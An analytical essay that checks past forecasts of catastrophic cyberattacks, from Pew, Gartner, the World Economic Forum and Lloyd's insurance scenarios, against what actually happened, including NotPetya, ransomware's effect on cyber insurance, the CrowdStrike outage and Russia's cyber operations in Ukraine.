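Some respondents gave reasons that don't match their votes. Dave Kissoondoyal, who ran KMP Global, voted yes and then wrote that he "would not say" a major attack would have caused widespread harm. Justin Reich of Harvard also voted yes, but argued that fear of retaliation would keep attacks at a fairly low level. Tim Bray, a software engineer, voted no while expecting "devastating economic attacks" on companies and perhaps whole economies. Because these mismatches occur on both sides, the 61% yes vote is a rough measure of what the group believed.

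### Did the attack happen?

On a strict reading, one attack must have damaged one nation's security and its ability to defend itself, and must also have killed a significant number of people or cost that nation tens of billions of dollars. NotPetya comes closest, but it caused no large known death toll, and the usual estimate of its cost is $10 billion worldwide. Ukraine's own losses can't have reached tens of billions unless that estimate is badly wrong. The answer is therefore no, and about 1,000 of the 1,642 respondents were wrong. This holds whether "by 2025" means the start or end of that year, because no known attack in 2025 came near the threshold.

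The question can be read loosely, by ignoring the words about national security and adding up losses in every country. On that reading, NotPetya just qualifies if "tens of billions" can mean ten billion, and those who answered yes were right. Most people would probably take the phrase to mean at least twenty billion, in which case NotPetya counts only if RAND's upper estimate is closer to the truth than the White House's figure.

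A cumulative reading counts many attacks together. Huitema voted yes partly because the theft of trade secrets had already caused losses "well worth tens of billions of dollars". If a long campaign of theft counts as "a major cyber attack", the answer is yes, but by his account it was already yes in 2013, so answering the question required no forecast.

The loose reading has the same weakness. Published estimates put the cost of the SoBig worm at $37 billion in 2003 and MyDoom at $38 billion in 2004, unadjusted for inflation. Either would have met Pew's money threshold about ten years before Pew asked the question. Few people remember a country losing its capacity to defend itself in 2003, so a large total loss is a poor test of the harm Pew had in mind.

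Anyone who rejects the worm estimates should be careful with NotPetya's $10 billion as well, since most of that is also guesswork.

The strict reading is the fairest to score, because it is the only one under which the event hadn't already happened. Under that reading, the majority's forecast was wrong.

The forecast that someone with no special knowledge should have made about the money threshold in 2013 depends heavily on whether they counted the worms. Johansmeyer's list has five events above $20 billion in 2025 dollars, all between 2000 and 2004. Over the 16 years from 1998 to 2013, that is 0.31 a year, which would mean 3.75 events in the next 12 years. If such events are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−3.75), or 98%. Someone who ignored the early years or rejected the estimates would instead have seen n years without such an event, and Laplace's rule would then give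 a chance of m/(n + m + 1) of at least one in the next m years.

| What the forecaster believed in 2013 | Chance of a $20 billion event in 2014–2025 |
|---|---|
| The worm estimates are right, and the rate is constant | 98% |
| Only 2005–2013 is relevant (nine years, no events) | 55% |
| The worm estimates are wrong (16 years, no events) | 41% |

Given these numbers, it was reasonable in 2013 to answer yes to the money question, even if the event then failed to happen. A lower probability was reasonable for the strict question, because none of the five worms would have counted. If the first row were correct, the chance of having no $20 billion event in 2014–2025 would have been only about 2%. So unless NotPetya cost that much, either the early figures are probably too high or such worms became much rarer after 2004.

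### Gartner on deaths and damages

Gartner made several forecasts about attacks on physical equipment. It published the first in September 2020, though that forecast is sometimes dated to 2021. Gartner (2020) predicted that the financial impact of fatal attacks on "cyber-physical systems" would "reach over $50 billion by 2023". These systems connect computers to the physical world, and Gartner's definition includes hospitals and clinics as well as factories and power stations. The figure included compensation, lawsuits, insurance, fines and damaged reputations, but not the value of the lives lost.

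Gartner didn't say whether it meant $50 billion a year or in total, but the forecast was wrong either way. At a generous $10 million per death, those costs would reach $50 billion only after 5,000 deaths, and no known series of attacks has killed nearly that many people. If we use hospital ransomware instead, the 74 attacks in the American study would have had to cost nearly $700 million each. Johansmeyer's figures for all large cyber events from 2017 to 2024, deadly or not, add up to only about $24 billion.

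The same press release included a forecast that 75% of chief executives would be personally liable for such incidents by 2024. This was plainly wrong if it meant that courts or regulators would hold them liable. If it meant only that the law would make this possible, checking it would require reviewing the law in every country, and it is unclear from the forecast which countries or whose chief executives count.

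The better-known forecast came in July 2021, when Gartner (2021) announced that by 2025 attackers would have "weaponized operational technology (OT) environments to successfully harm or kill humans". Wam Voster, the analyst behind the forecast, gave two recent examples in TechTarget's *Gartner*: the Colonial Pipeline attack and an incident in Oldsmar, Florida, in which someone remotely tampered with the water supply. Neither is known to have injured anyone, so the examples supported a forecast of disruption better than one of deaths.

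Gartner changed the wording twice, in ways that affect whether the forecast counts as correct. In December 2021, it replaced operational technology with "a critical infrastructure cyber-physical system" but still predicted harm or death by 2025 (Gartner, 2021). In June 2022, it went back to operational technology and predicted "human casualties" (Gartner, 2022).

No one is publicly known to have died from an attack on operational technology in the period, so the forecast was wrong about killing. "Harm" is harder to judge. An attack that cut off someone's heating on a winter night would harm them, and so might one that only frightened them. That part of the forecast can't be scored because readers could disagree about whether it came true. "Casualties" is a better word because it normally means people killed or injured, and on that wording the forecast looks like a miss.

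The December version did better because Gartner defined cyber-physical systems broadly. If a blood-testing laboratory counts as critical infrastructure, the 2024 attack on Synnovis in London, with one confirmed death, fulfilled the forecast before its deadline. But the attackers wanted a ransom, and they harmed patients by disrupting tests, not by making equipment dangerous. It is fair to call the forecast partly right, but the success is weak because hospital ransomware had probably killed patients before Gartner made the forecast.

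Gartner's June 2022 list also included a forecast that was easier to check. Gartner predicted that by the end of 2025, 30% of countries would have passed laws on ransomware payments, fines and negotiations, up from less than 1% in 2021. People can count such laws, though they might disagree about a few borderline ones.

The items on that list can fairly be scored as forecasts, because Gartner called them predictions in press releases that said what "will" happen and by when. Gartner also told clients to use them as "strategic planning assumptions", which makes them sound more like scenarios.

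The stories from the "Threatcasting 2026" exercise are scenarios rather than forecasts, so the arrival of 2026 doesn't make them right or wrong. In threatcasting, groups imagine a threat about ten years away and then work backwards to find steps that might prevent it.

### The World Economic Forum's two-year forecast

In January 2023, news outlets reported that nearly all business and security leaders expected a cyber catastrophe within two years. The source was the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2023* (2023), written with the consultancy Accenture. Respondents rated how likely it was that geopolitical instability would lead to a "far-reaching, catastrophic cyber event" in the next two years. The results chart shows three answers: "not very likely", "moderately likely" and "very likely". The Forum added the last two together to get 93% of security leaders and 86% of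 business leaders. Fewer than half of either group chose "very likely".

The claim then became stronger as it was repeated. The World Economic Forum's press release, *Geopolitical Instability Raises Threat of ‘Catastrophic Cyberattack in Next Two Years’* (2023), shortened "moderately likely or very likely" to "likely". Its headline also replaced "event" with "cyberattack", which rules out the accidents that the original question had allowed. The headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *#WEF23* (2023) then described a catastrophe as "imminent".

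Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, made a similar mistake at the launch event in January 2023. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he presented $10.5 trillion as criminals' estimated revenue, but Cybersecurity Ventures had forecast that sum as the cost of cybercrime in 2025.

According to the press release, the research included surveys, workshops and interviews with more than 300 experts and executives, but the survey had only 117 responses. If these were split evenly between security and business leaders, the gap between 93% and 86% would be about four people. The Forum sent the survey to several of its own communities and to Accenture's clients. Accenture sells security services, so its clients may have been unusually worried or well informed about attacks.

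Large cyber incidents in the two years after the report included the MOVEit thefts, the attack on Change Healthcare and the CrowdStrike outage. Criminals carried out the first two, and a faulty software update caused the third. None is known to have resulted from geopolitical instability, and none clearly cost tens of billions of dollars.

The Forum's finding can't be scored because its wording is too vague. If "catastrophic" means at least level B (one event that costs tens of billions), the event didn't happen. But the Forum didn't define the word by a number of deaths or dollars, and someone stranded at an airport by the CrowdStrike outage in July 2024 might well call it catastrophic. "Moderately likely" might also mean 30% to one respondent and 60% to another, and the fact that the event didn't happen wouldn't prove either of them wrong.

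The leaders probably didn't have the same event in mind as Pew's respondents. If an event has an even chance of happening within 12 years and the risk is constant, its chance in any two-year period is only about 11% (1 − 0.5^(1/6)). So either the leaders thought the danger had risen sharply, which is plausible in the first year of a full-scale war in Ukraine, or they were thinking of something milder.

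A less dramatic question in the same survey would have made a better forecast. Among leaders of organisations, 43% thought an attack was likely to materially affect their own organisation within two years. They would later know whether one had, so the Forum could have asked them afterwards. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) does report how organisations rate themselves over time. In it, 35% of small organisations considered their ability to withstand attacks inadequate, seven times the share in 2022, while the share among large ones had nearly halved. These ratings are useful, but they measure confidence rather than how many organisations an attack had harmed.

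### Verdicts on the dated forecasts

The table uses the strict reading of the Pew question and leaves out Clarke, Panetta, Rid and Lawson, who set no deadlines.

| Forecaster | Wording | Date | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew and Elon canvass, the 61% who said yes | A major attack will have caused "widespread harm" to a nation's security | By 2025 | NotPetya came closest, at about $10 billion worldwide | Miss (a hit only on looser readings) |
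| Pew and Elon canvass, the 39% who said no | No such attack | By 2025 | As above | Hit (a miss on looser readings) |
| Gartner, September 2020 | Fatal attacks on cyber-physical systems will cost over $50 billion | By 2023 | No known deaths or losses on that scale | Miss |
| Gartner, September 2020 | 75% of chief executives personally liable for such incidents | By 2024 | Nothing close to 75% held liable | Miss if it means held liable, otherwise cannot be scored |
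| Gartner, July 2021 | Attackers will have used operational technology to "harm or kill humans" | By 2025 | No publicly known deaths by this route | Miss on deaths, cannot be scored on "harm" |
| Gartner, December 2021 | The same, for a "critical infrastructure cyber-physical system" | By 2025 | One confirmed death after the Synnovis attack | Partly right |
| Gartner, June 2022 | Attacks on operational technology will have caused "human casualties" | By 2025 | No publicly known deaths or injuries by this route | Miss |
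| World Economic Forum survey, January 2023 | "Catastrophic cyber event" from geopolitical instability moderately or very likely | Within two years | Large events, but none known to fit the stated cause | Cannot be scored |

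## 2015 to 2024: insurers' disaster scenarios and the losses that came instead

Gartner and the World Economic Forum lost little when their forecasts failed. Insurers have good reason to estimate cyber risk accurately, because they have to pay the claims if they underestimate it and lose customers to cheaper rivals if they overestimate it. But like security firms, they can also gain from describing the danger vividly.

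Insurers' biggest fear is one event that hits thousands of customers at once. House fires in different cities are mostly independent, but a single flaw in a widely used program could lead to claims worldwide on the same day. From 2015, the insurance market Lloyd's of London and its partners published a series of scenarios to estimate how large the losses might be.

### How insurers model a cyber disaster

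Modellers start with something that many companies share, such as an operating system or a supplier. They then estimate how many companies depend on it, what fraction of them a disaster would hit, how long the outage would last and what each day would cost.

Suppose 100,000 companies, each with sales of $1 million a day, rely on the same cloud provider. An attack disrupts 30% of them for three days, and each loses a quarter of its sales over those days. The total loss is 100,000 × 0.3 × 3 × $1 million × 0.25, or $22.5 billion. But the share of companies hit, the length of the outage and the share of sales lost are rough guesses. Doubling all three raises the loss to $180 billion, and halving them cuts it to $2.8 billion.

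Finally, modellers estimate how likely such a loss is. A computer simulates random events for, say, 10,000 years and ranks the years by loss. The 50th-worst year gives the "1-in-200-year" loss, which has a 0.5% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any one year. Hurricane modellers can base these simulations on long weather records, but cyberattack modellers have few large events to go on, so their probabilities depend heavily on judgement. Inga Beale, then chief executive of Lloyd's, said it was "such a difficult task" to understand how losses would accumulate in a big event (Insurance Journal, 2017).

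### The main scenarios

In *Business Blackout* (2015), Lloyd's and Cambridge University researchers described a hypothetical attack on the American power grid. Hackers hide a malicious program in power company control rooms for months, then use it one July day to wreck 50 generators. The blackout hits 93 million people in 15 states and Washington DC. About half of the affected area has power again within three days, but parts of New York City go without it for up to two weeks.

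In the mildest version, businesses directly lose $61 billion in sales. The headline figure of $243 billion comes from a model of the whole economy and counts the output lost over five years. In the most extreme version, the attack wrecks 100 generators and the loss passes $1 trillion.

*Counting the cost* (Maynard, 2017), a joint study by Lloyd's and the modelling firm Cyence, presents the next scenario, in which activists cause a cloud failure by tampering with the software that lets a provider run many customers' systems on one machine. An outage of two and a half to three days would cost $53 billion on average, with a 95% range of $15.6 billion to $121.4 billion. Large companies make up only 0.3% of the businesses in the model but bear 84% of the loss.

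A second study linked to Lloyd's, described in Verisk's *Failure of a top cloud service provider could cost US economy*, estimated the loss at $15 billion, with a range of $11 billion to $19 billion. It covers just the United States, while Cyence's figure also includes Canada and Europe. Even so, the narrow range probably reflects the assumptions the modellers held fixed more than a good understanding of cloud failures. Woods and Wolff (2024) point out in *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* that no outage had yet hit all of one provider's data centres at once.

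*Bashe attack* (2019), by the Singapore research project CyRiM, describes a scenario in which a ransomware worm spreads by email and locks nearly 30 million devices within a day. The criminals demand $700 per device. They have learned from WannaCry, which exploited a flaw that already had a patch and contained an off switch that someone triggered by registering a $10.69 web address. Losses range from $85 billion in the mildest version to $193 billion in the worst, in which the worm attacks two operating systems and wipes backups. CyRiM also calls the growth of cyber insurance "both necessary and inevitable", a conclusion that favors the insurers who helped fund the project.

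The largest figure came in October 2023, when Lloyd's described an attack on a major financial payments system that would cost the world $3.5 trillion over five years (*Lloyd's systemic risk scenario reveals global economy exposed to $3.5trn*). That figure is a weighted average of three versions of the scenario, with costs ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion.

| Scenario | Loss | Probability given |
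|---|---|---|
| US blackout, 2015 | $243 billion to $1,024 billion over five years | Within the "1:200" benchmark, so at least 0.5% a year |
| Cloud failure, 2017 | $53 billion on average | Labelled "extreme" |
| Bashe worm, 2019 | $85 billion to $193 billion | Described as unlikely |
| Payments attack, 2023 | $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion over five years | 3.32% for the mildest version, 0.12% for the worst |

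None of these events has happened, but that doesn't make any of the scenarios a failed forecast. The reports on the blackout and the Bashe worm both state that they are not predictions, and "unlikely" is as hard to score as the World Economic Forum's "moderately likely".

Even the numerical probabilities are hard to test. If the blackout had a 0.5% chance of happening each year, there was a 95% chance that it would not happen in ten years, so the modellers should have expected a decade without one. Later in 2015, hackers did carry out a much smaller attack on a power grid, cutting off about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for up to six hours.

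Lloyd's probabilities for the payments attack are inconsistent. It gives the mildest version a 3.32% chance of happening within five years, but also calls it a 1-in-30-year event. A 1-in-30-year event has about a 16% chance of happening within five years, while a 3.32% chance over five years makes it roughly a 1-in-150-year event. If there is no attack by October 2028, when the five years end, that result will fit either figure comfortably.

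### Ransomware and the price of insurance

Insurers also make a simpler forecast whenever they set a price. A policy usually lasts a year, so its price reflects what the insurer expects to pay out by a known date. The usual check on that forecast is the loss ratio, the cost of claims and handling them divided by premiums. An insurer with a ratio of 73% has 27 cents of each premium dollar left for commissions, other expenses and profit.

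For years, underwriters (the people who decide whom to insure and at what price) had little evidence to go on. Around the turn of the century, AIG priced cover for an attack that knocked a company offline by comparing it to a fire. The product's creator later called the estimate "a complete guess". Some later insurers copied each other. One explained that it had analysed its competitors' rates, which a presenter at the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, translated as "We're using someone else's guess." Others took prices from other kinds of insurance.

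By the mid-2010s insurers had settled on the theft of personal data as the main danger. Woods and Wolff explain that this made large companies seem the riskiest customers, because they held the most payment card numbers and faced the most expensive lawsuits. This focus also made cyber insurance look like a safe business. In 2018 the median American cyber insurer had a loss ratio of 35%, against 62% for property and casualty insurance generally. More insurers entered the market, and customers favoured those that asked the fewest questions. A manager at Munich Re, which insures other insurers, recalled "almost zero-question underwriting for pretty sizable risks" in Insurance Journal's *Cyber Underwriting Changes* (2021).

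Ransomware disproved the assumption about who was at risk. An extortionist can target any organisation that can't work without its computers, such as a town hall, a law firm or a small factory, even if it stores no card numbers to steal.

Brad Gow, who ran cyber insurance at Sompo International, said his company had its first multimillion-dollar ransomware loss in the second quarter of 2019. It then took "a wait-and-see attitude", like the rest of the market. In mid-2020 ransomware gangs began to steal data as well as lock it, so good backups no longer fully protected a company. The gangs also searched victims' files for insurance documents to find out how much cover they had.

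Howden's *Cyber Insurance*, a broker's report, puts the average American ransom payment at $43,600 in 2019, $169,500 in 2020 and $220,300 in early 2021. Attacks rose by 232% between 2019 and 2021, according to S&P Global. Meanwhile, Actuarial Review's *Cyber Challenges* reports, the data breaches that insurers had prepared for were declining.

The rating agency Fitch tracked insurers' losses on standalone cyber policies. Its figures for 2015 to 2020 are in Insurance Journal (2021), its 2021 figure is in Insurance Journal's *Cyber Premiums Rapidly Grew 74% in 2021* (2022), and its figures for 2022 and 2023 are in Insurance Journal (2024).

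| Year | Loss ratio | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | 42% on average | Fairly stable until 2018 |
| 2020 | 73% | Rises below 10% at first, around 20% by year end |
| 2021 | 65% | US rises of 96% in the third quarter and 130% in the fourth |
| 2022 | 43% | Rose further |
| 2023 | 44% | Slight global falls in the second half |

Relative to premiums, claims in 2020 were therefore about 1.7 times their level in the previous five years (73 ÷ 42). Loss ratios varied widely between insurers. In 2021, AIG's was 131%, while Hartford's was 16%.

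The ratio fell in 2021 because insurers were charging much more, not because ransomware eased off. Premiums for separate cyber policies grew by 92% that year while the ratio fell only from 72% (Fitch's revised figure for 2020) to 65%, so total claims must have risen by something like 70%. Marsh, a large broker, recorded the 130% rise in American prices, and Insurance Journal's *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Keep Moderating, With Exception of Cyber* (2022) attributes it to more frequent and more severe ransomware claims.

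Higher prices alone couldn't fix the problem. Gow described customers who had paid a premium of $23,000 and suffered a $2 million loss three weeks later, equal to 87 years of premiums. Insurers cut the maximum they would pay and began asking detailed questions about backups and remote access. Many also demanded multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password. This is adaptive defence: defenders change what they do as attacks appear, so harm grows more slowly than attackers' capability.

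Some evidence suggests that insurers helped reduce ransomware losses. One insurance technology firm scanned its customers' networks, warned them about weaknesses that ransomware gangs were using, and reported 65% fewer ransomware claims between April and September 2020. But the firm was evaluating its own service, and Woods and Wolff caution that the recovery in 2022 may be partly due to the war in Ukraine, which disrupted the gangs.

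Cyber insurance paid out only 48% of premiums over the nine years to 2023. Insurers had two bad years because of ransomware, but they could recover because they could reprice every policy within twelve months. Their customers also bore losses, including whatever exceeded their cover. The Munich Re manager had warned in 2021 that "sometimes this market has a short memory". Prices later started falling, according to S&P Global, and *Cyber insurers brace for more ransomware as soft market drags on* (Davis, 2025) reports that by December 2025 they were low again while ransomware was rising.

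### How NotPetya got out of Ukraine

In the blackout scenario, the attackers damage exactly the 50 generators they choose. The Russian officers behind NotPetya had much less control over where their worm spread.

They broke into the small company that made M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program, and used its update system to deliver the worm. Much of Ukrainian business used M.E.Doc, including the local offices of foreign companies. Once NotPetya was running on one computer, it collected the passwords stored in memory and used them to log in to others on the same network. It also carried EternalBlue, a break-in tool stolen from the NSA that worked on machines without a patch Microsoft had issued in March 2017. A password taken from one unpatched computer could therefore give the worm access to hundreds of patched ones.

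If a company's office in Odesa shared a network with its headquarters abroad, NotPetya could reach the headquarters in minutes. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, which took ten days. Its chairman later said that shipping volumes had dropped by only 20% because staff did the work by hand. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but the attackers had no way to restore the data even if a victim paid.

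A modeller would have done better to list the companies connected to a computer in Ukraine than the companies Russia wanted to hurt, because the second list would have left out Maersk.

*Counting the cost* came out about three weeks after NotPetya struck. Maynard explains that the study used activists and criminals as its attackers partly to avoid arguments about insurance exclusions for war and terrorism. That made the losses easier to calculate, but it left out the kind of attacker that had just caused the costliest cyber event in more than a decade. NotPetya led to such an argument when the drugmaker Merck claimed on its property insurance and its insurers refused to pay, saying the attack was an act of war. American courts sided with Merck.

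### Two failures at a single supplier

Change Healthcare passes bills and payments between American health providers and insurers. It handled about 15 billion transactions a year and roughly one in three patient records. On 12 February 2024 criminals used a stolen password to enter a remote-access system without multi-factor authentication. Nine days later they launched ransomware, and UnitedHealth, which owns Change, disconnected Change's systems to contain it.

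Hospitals and clinics could mostly keep treating patients, but many couldn't bill for the work. Pharmacies couldn't check patients' insurance coverage. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 94% reported financial harm and 74% reported direct effects on patient care. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom and lent providers nearly $9 billion to keep them going. Much of the missing money was only delayed, which is one reason the cost is hard to estimate. UnitedHealth put its own costs for 2024 at about $3.1 billion, nearly twice the figure on Johansmeyer's list.

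Lloyd's published its scenario of a worldwide payments system failure four months before the attack on Change Healthcare. That attack is the closest real event to the scenario so far, and it cost roughly a thousandth as much as the scenario's mildest version. It isn't a fair test of a worldwide failure, though, because Change Healthcare served one industry in one country.

The other failure came from a faulty software update rather than an attack. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, which helps it detect intruders but means a fault can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 it sent out an update that made the software try to read a 21st piece of data when there were only 20. Computers crashed, restarted, loaded the same file and crashed again. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but it had already disabled about 8.5 million machines. Technicians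 often had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

The CrowdStrike outage closely resembled the cloud scenario. In both, altered code made systems crash every time they restarted, and the damage spread through a supplier that customers trusted. The main difference was the time needed to find the cause. In the scenario, someone has hidden the malicious code, so finding it takes a day and writing a first patch takes another. CrowdStrike knew what it had just sent out and had a strong incentive to help.

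Cyence had estimated that a shorter cloud outage, of 12 to 18 hours, would cost $4.6 billion, with a range of $1.6 billion to $10.9 billion. The two competing estimates of the CrowdStrike outage's cost, $1.7 billion and $5.4 billion, also fall within that range. The Bashe scenario's $85 billion fits less well. At CrowdStrike's cost per machine, 30 million infected devices would cost between $6 billion and $19 billion, although recovering locked data would take longer than deleting one file.

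### Spectacular attacks and ordinary harm

The scenarios concentrated on single, spectacular attacks, while most of the harm came from repeated crime, spillover and accidents. Insurers had reason to study rare disasters, because they can raise prices after a run of moderate claims, but one event on the scale of the Bashe worm could bankrupt an insurer before it has the chance. Their mistake was asking customers almost nothing about the security weaknesses that ordinary criminals would use.

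One exception to the pattern is a flood of ordinary attacks that turned out smaller than many experts expected. The expected attacks would exploit a flaw in Log4j, a free component that programmers use to record what their software does. In December 2021 the public learned that an attacker could take over a computer by getting Log4j to record a short line of text. A vast number of programs contained the component, and Jen Easterly, who led the American cybersecurity agency CISA, called the flaw one of the most serious she had seen in her career.

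In July 2022 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and company experts, found that attackers had exploited the Log4j software flaw less than many experts had predicted. It knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that had used the flaw. It also warned that nobody kept a reliable count of such attacks, so some may have gone unseen.

The forecast of disaster from Log4j may have been partly self-defeating, because defenders worked through the holidays to prevent it. One government department alone spent 33,000 hours on the response. But the board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or more, so attackers still had plenty of targets. Another likely reason the damage was limited is that Log4j sat inside thousands of different programs, and an attack that worked on one often needed changes to work on the next.

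Bruce Schneier's warning of September 2016 is a different kind of exception, because a dramatic attack soon followed. He wrote that someone was testing the defences of companies that run basic parts of the internet, flooding them with more and more traffic to find their breaking point. He suspected a state, probably China or Russia.

On 21 October a flood of traffic hit Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for hours, mostly in the United States. Schneier had given no date, so his warning cannot be scored, but he was right about the weak point and the method, though he seems to have been wrong about the culprit. The traffic came from cameras and home routers hijacked by Mirai, a program that three young Americans had written and posted online for anyone to copy. In 2020 someone who had been a minor at the time pleaded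 guilty to taking part in the attack. The group had been trying to knock Sony's PlayStation network offline.

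## 2022 and 2023: the war in Ukraine and a public forecasting tournament

Schneier seems to have been wrong about who was testing the internet's defences in 2016, but in early 2022 it was clear who the attacker would be. Russia had massed about 100,000 troops near Ukraine, and its hackers had already caused two blackouts there and released NotPetya. A war between the two countries seemed more likely than any other to open with a cyber catastrophe.

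### What people expected

On 12 January 2022 Jason Healey, a former White House official who now studies cyber conflict at Columbia University, predicted that if Russia invaded Ukraine soon, its "opening salvo" would probably be a cyberattack. Russian spies had recently broken into American agencies and companies through SolarWinds, a network management program. *Preparing for Inevitable Cyber Surprise* (Healey, 2022) also describes a scenario in which Russia used a similar, undiscovered break-in to wipe data at thousands of organisations and frighten the US government out of helping Ukraine.

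William Courtney and Peter Wilson of RAND wrote in The Hill that Russia "would likely employ massive cyber and electronic warfare tools", along with long-range missiles, to create "shock and awe". Keith Alexander, a former head of the NSA, warned that the world could be facing its "first full-scale cyber war", according to The Markup. *Assessing Russian Cyber and Information Warfare in Ukraine* (Kerr, 2023) reports that most early war games of an invasion began with attacks that took out Ukraine's internet and perhaps its power grid. It also says some analysts feared explosions, floods and toxic leaks, because they thought Russia had held back in peacetime and would not in a war.

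People also worried about NATO countries. The American agency CISA feared that an attack on Ukraine would spread around the world as NotPetya had (Atlantic Council, *Confronting Russia's Cyber Power*, 2025). Others expected Russia to attack Western banks in revenge for sanctions. On 21 March, almost a month into the war, President Biden urged American companies to strengthen their defences immediately (Marañon, *White House Statement and Briefing on Nation's Cybersecurity*, 2022). He called cyberattacks one of the tools Vladimir Putin was "most likely to use" (quoted in Brookings, *White House warns of possible Russian cyberattack*).

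On 8 February, by contrast, Lennart Maschmeyer and Nadiya Kostyuk predicted in War on the Rocks' *There Is No Cyber 'Shock and Awe'* that military force would remain Russia's main instrument and that cyberattacks would bring marginal gains at best. They thought the biggest cyber danger was an attack that spread further than its makers intended. Their evidence came partly from thousands of cyber and military operations in Ukraine between 2014 and 2016. Military operations by one side tended to provoke more from the other, but they found no significant link between the fighting and the hacking. They also asked why Russia would go to the expense of mobilising an army if hackers could do the job. Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted that month that most academic research also pointed to a supporting role for hacking.

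The two camps disagreed about whether the past was a good guide. Healey argued that states had avoided crippling attacks because recent decades had been fairly peaceful, so the record offered little evidence about a major war. Maschmeyer and Kostyuk, responding to forecasts like his, argued that an invasion would involve the same hackers as before, with the same skills, attacking the same sorts of target.

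### What Russian hackers did

About an hour before Russian troops crossed the border on 24 February, Russian military intelligence attacked the satellite internet company Viasat, whose customers included Ukraine's army and police. The hackers got into the network that controlled the service and sent commands that overwrote key data in customers' modems. Several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost their connections. The attack also affected more than 5,800 wind turbines in Germany.

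Bateman (2022), in *Russia’s Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, examines how much the Viasat hack helped Russia. A senior Ukrainian official, Victor Zhora, first spoke of "a really huge loss in communications", then said that the army had used Viasat only as a backup. Ukrainian commanders near Kyiv lost contact with their troops, but they blamed radio jamming. Bateman thinks the hack plausibly made their communication problems worse, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

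Russia also released a wave of wipers, programs that destroy data. Microsoft counted 22 organisations attacked in the first week of the war. Over the next five weeks the rate fell to about three attacks a week, and to one by mid-April. For comparison, one security firm's list of important wiper incidents worldwide from 2012 to 2018 has eight entries. Microsoft found that the attacks in Ukraine had permanently destroyed files on hundreds of systems but had a limited effect on the victims' operations.

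On 8 April the military unit that had attacked Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016 tried again. Zhora said the hackers had planned to cut power to 1.5 to 2 million people. Ukraine's computer emergency response team and the security firm ESET found the malware and stopped the attack in progress.

Bateman wrote in December 2022 that no wartime cyberattack on Ukraine's industrial controls was known to have succeeded, but Lawfare's *Cyber Conflict and Subversion in the Russia-Ukraine War* later listed a September 2022 sabotage of the power grid among the few operations that mattered. It also lists the December 2023 attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, which left about 24 million subscribers without service, many of them for days. That attack therefore reached level C (about a billion dollars in losses, or essential services stopped for days). Nothing in the war came close to level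 A, which would require thousands of deaths from hacking or the breakdown of the country's essential services.

Outside Ukraine, Russia used hacking mostly to spy. The clearest exception was a ransomware attack in October 2022 on transport and logistics companies, two of them in Ukraine and one in Poland. No Russian attack on Western banks or American infrastructure in 2022 or 2023 is known to have reached the scale that was feared.

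| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healey | An invasion in the coming weeks would probably open with cyberattacks | Viasat and wiper attacks just before the invasion | Hit |
| Courtney and Wilson | Russia would probably use "massive" cyber tools to create "shock and awe" | A record number of wiper attacks, but no collapse | Partly right |
| Maschmeyer and Kostyuk | Military force would be Russia's main instrument, and cyberattacks would add little | Missiles and artillery did nearly all the damage | Hit |
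| Alexander | The world could face its "first full-scale cyber war" | Depends on the definition | Cannot be scored |
| Biden | Cyberattacks were among the tools Putin was most likely to use | No large attack on the United States known in 2022 or 2023 | Cannot be scored, because it had no date |

Healey and his opponents could both be right because he had forecast that Russia would use cyberattacks, and they had forecast that the attacks would make little difference. The alarmed forecasts were wrong mainly about the damage. Healey's argument about peacetime was also half right, since Russia attacked far more often once the war began but the extra attacks achieved little. His scenario of a direct confrontation between Russia and the United States remains untested.

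### Was there a cyberwar?

Some well-informed people reject the idea that Russia's cyberattacks failed. David Cattler and Daniel Black, then intelligence officials at NATO, argued in April 2022 that the attacks had been Russia's "biggest military success to date in the war". In their essay, which Majalla republished, they called the view that Russia had done little "a dangerous misdiagnosis" and described a coordinated campaign to give Russian forces an early advantage. Rid, whose book argued that cyber war would not take place, also wrote in Almendron's *Why You Haven't Heard About the Secret Cyberwar in Ukraine* that reports of its absence were misleading.

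The best evidence for Cattler and Black's view is the timing and number of the first attacks. They estimated that on 24 February alone Russia deployed more destructive programs than all other cyber powers typically use in a year. That required planning, and somebody must have told the hackers when the invasion would start. Their case is weaker for the period after the first weeks. Microsoft reported that hackers were inside a nuclear power company's network the day before Russian troops seized the company's largest plant, but the intrusion apparently disabled nothing, so it is poor evidence that hacking helped the troops.

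Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Kerr observes that people in governments and security companies tended to describe how much hacking there was, while outside analysts asked whether it changed the war. Even Cattler and Black wrote that no single domain of operations decides a war. People who fought off attacks during those months also saw intrusions that never became public, so their view deserves some weight, though a national blackout would be harder to keep secret than a break-in.

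### Why the damage was limited

Bateman rated the importance of 25 proposed explanations. He concluded that several factors mattered, and that reversing even one or two of the major ones probably wouldn't have made Russia's hackers much more useful. His ratings are judgements about a single war, so nobody can test them properly, but he gives reasons that others can check.

One explanation for why hacking mattered so little is that missiles were more effective. Lonergan, Lonergan and colleagues (2022), in *Putin's invasion of Ukraine didn't rely on cyberwarfare*, pointed out that shelling a power substation is much simpler than hacking it from Moscow. In November 2022 President Zelensky said that recent strikes on the power system had left 4.5 million people without electricity. Russian forces could also shut off internet service in a captured area by taking over the provider's building. But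 this explanation doesn't account for why Russia's cyberattacks on the grid failed, and it applies only where a country is willing to fire missiles.

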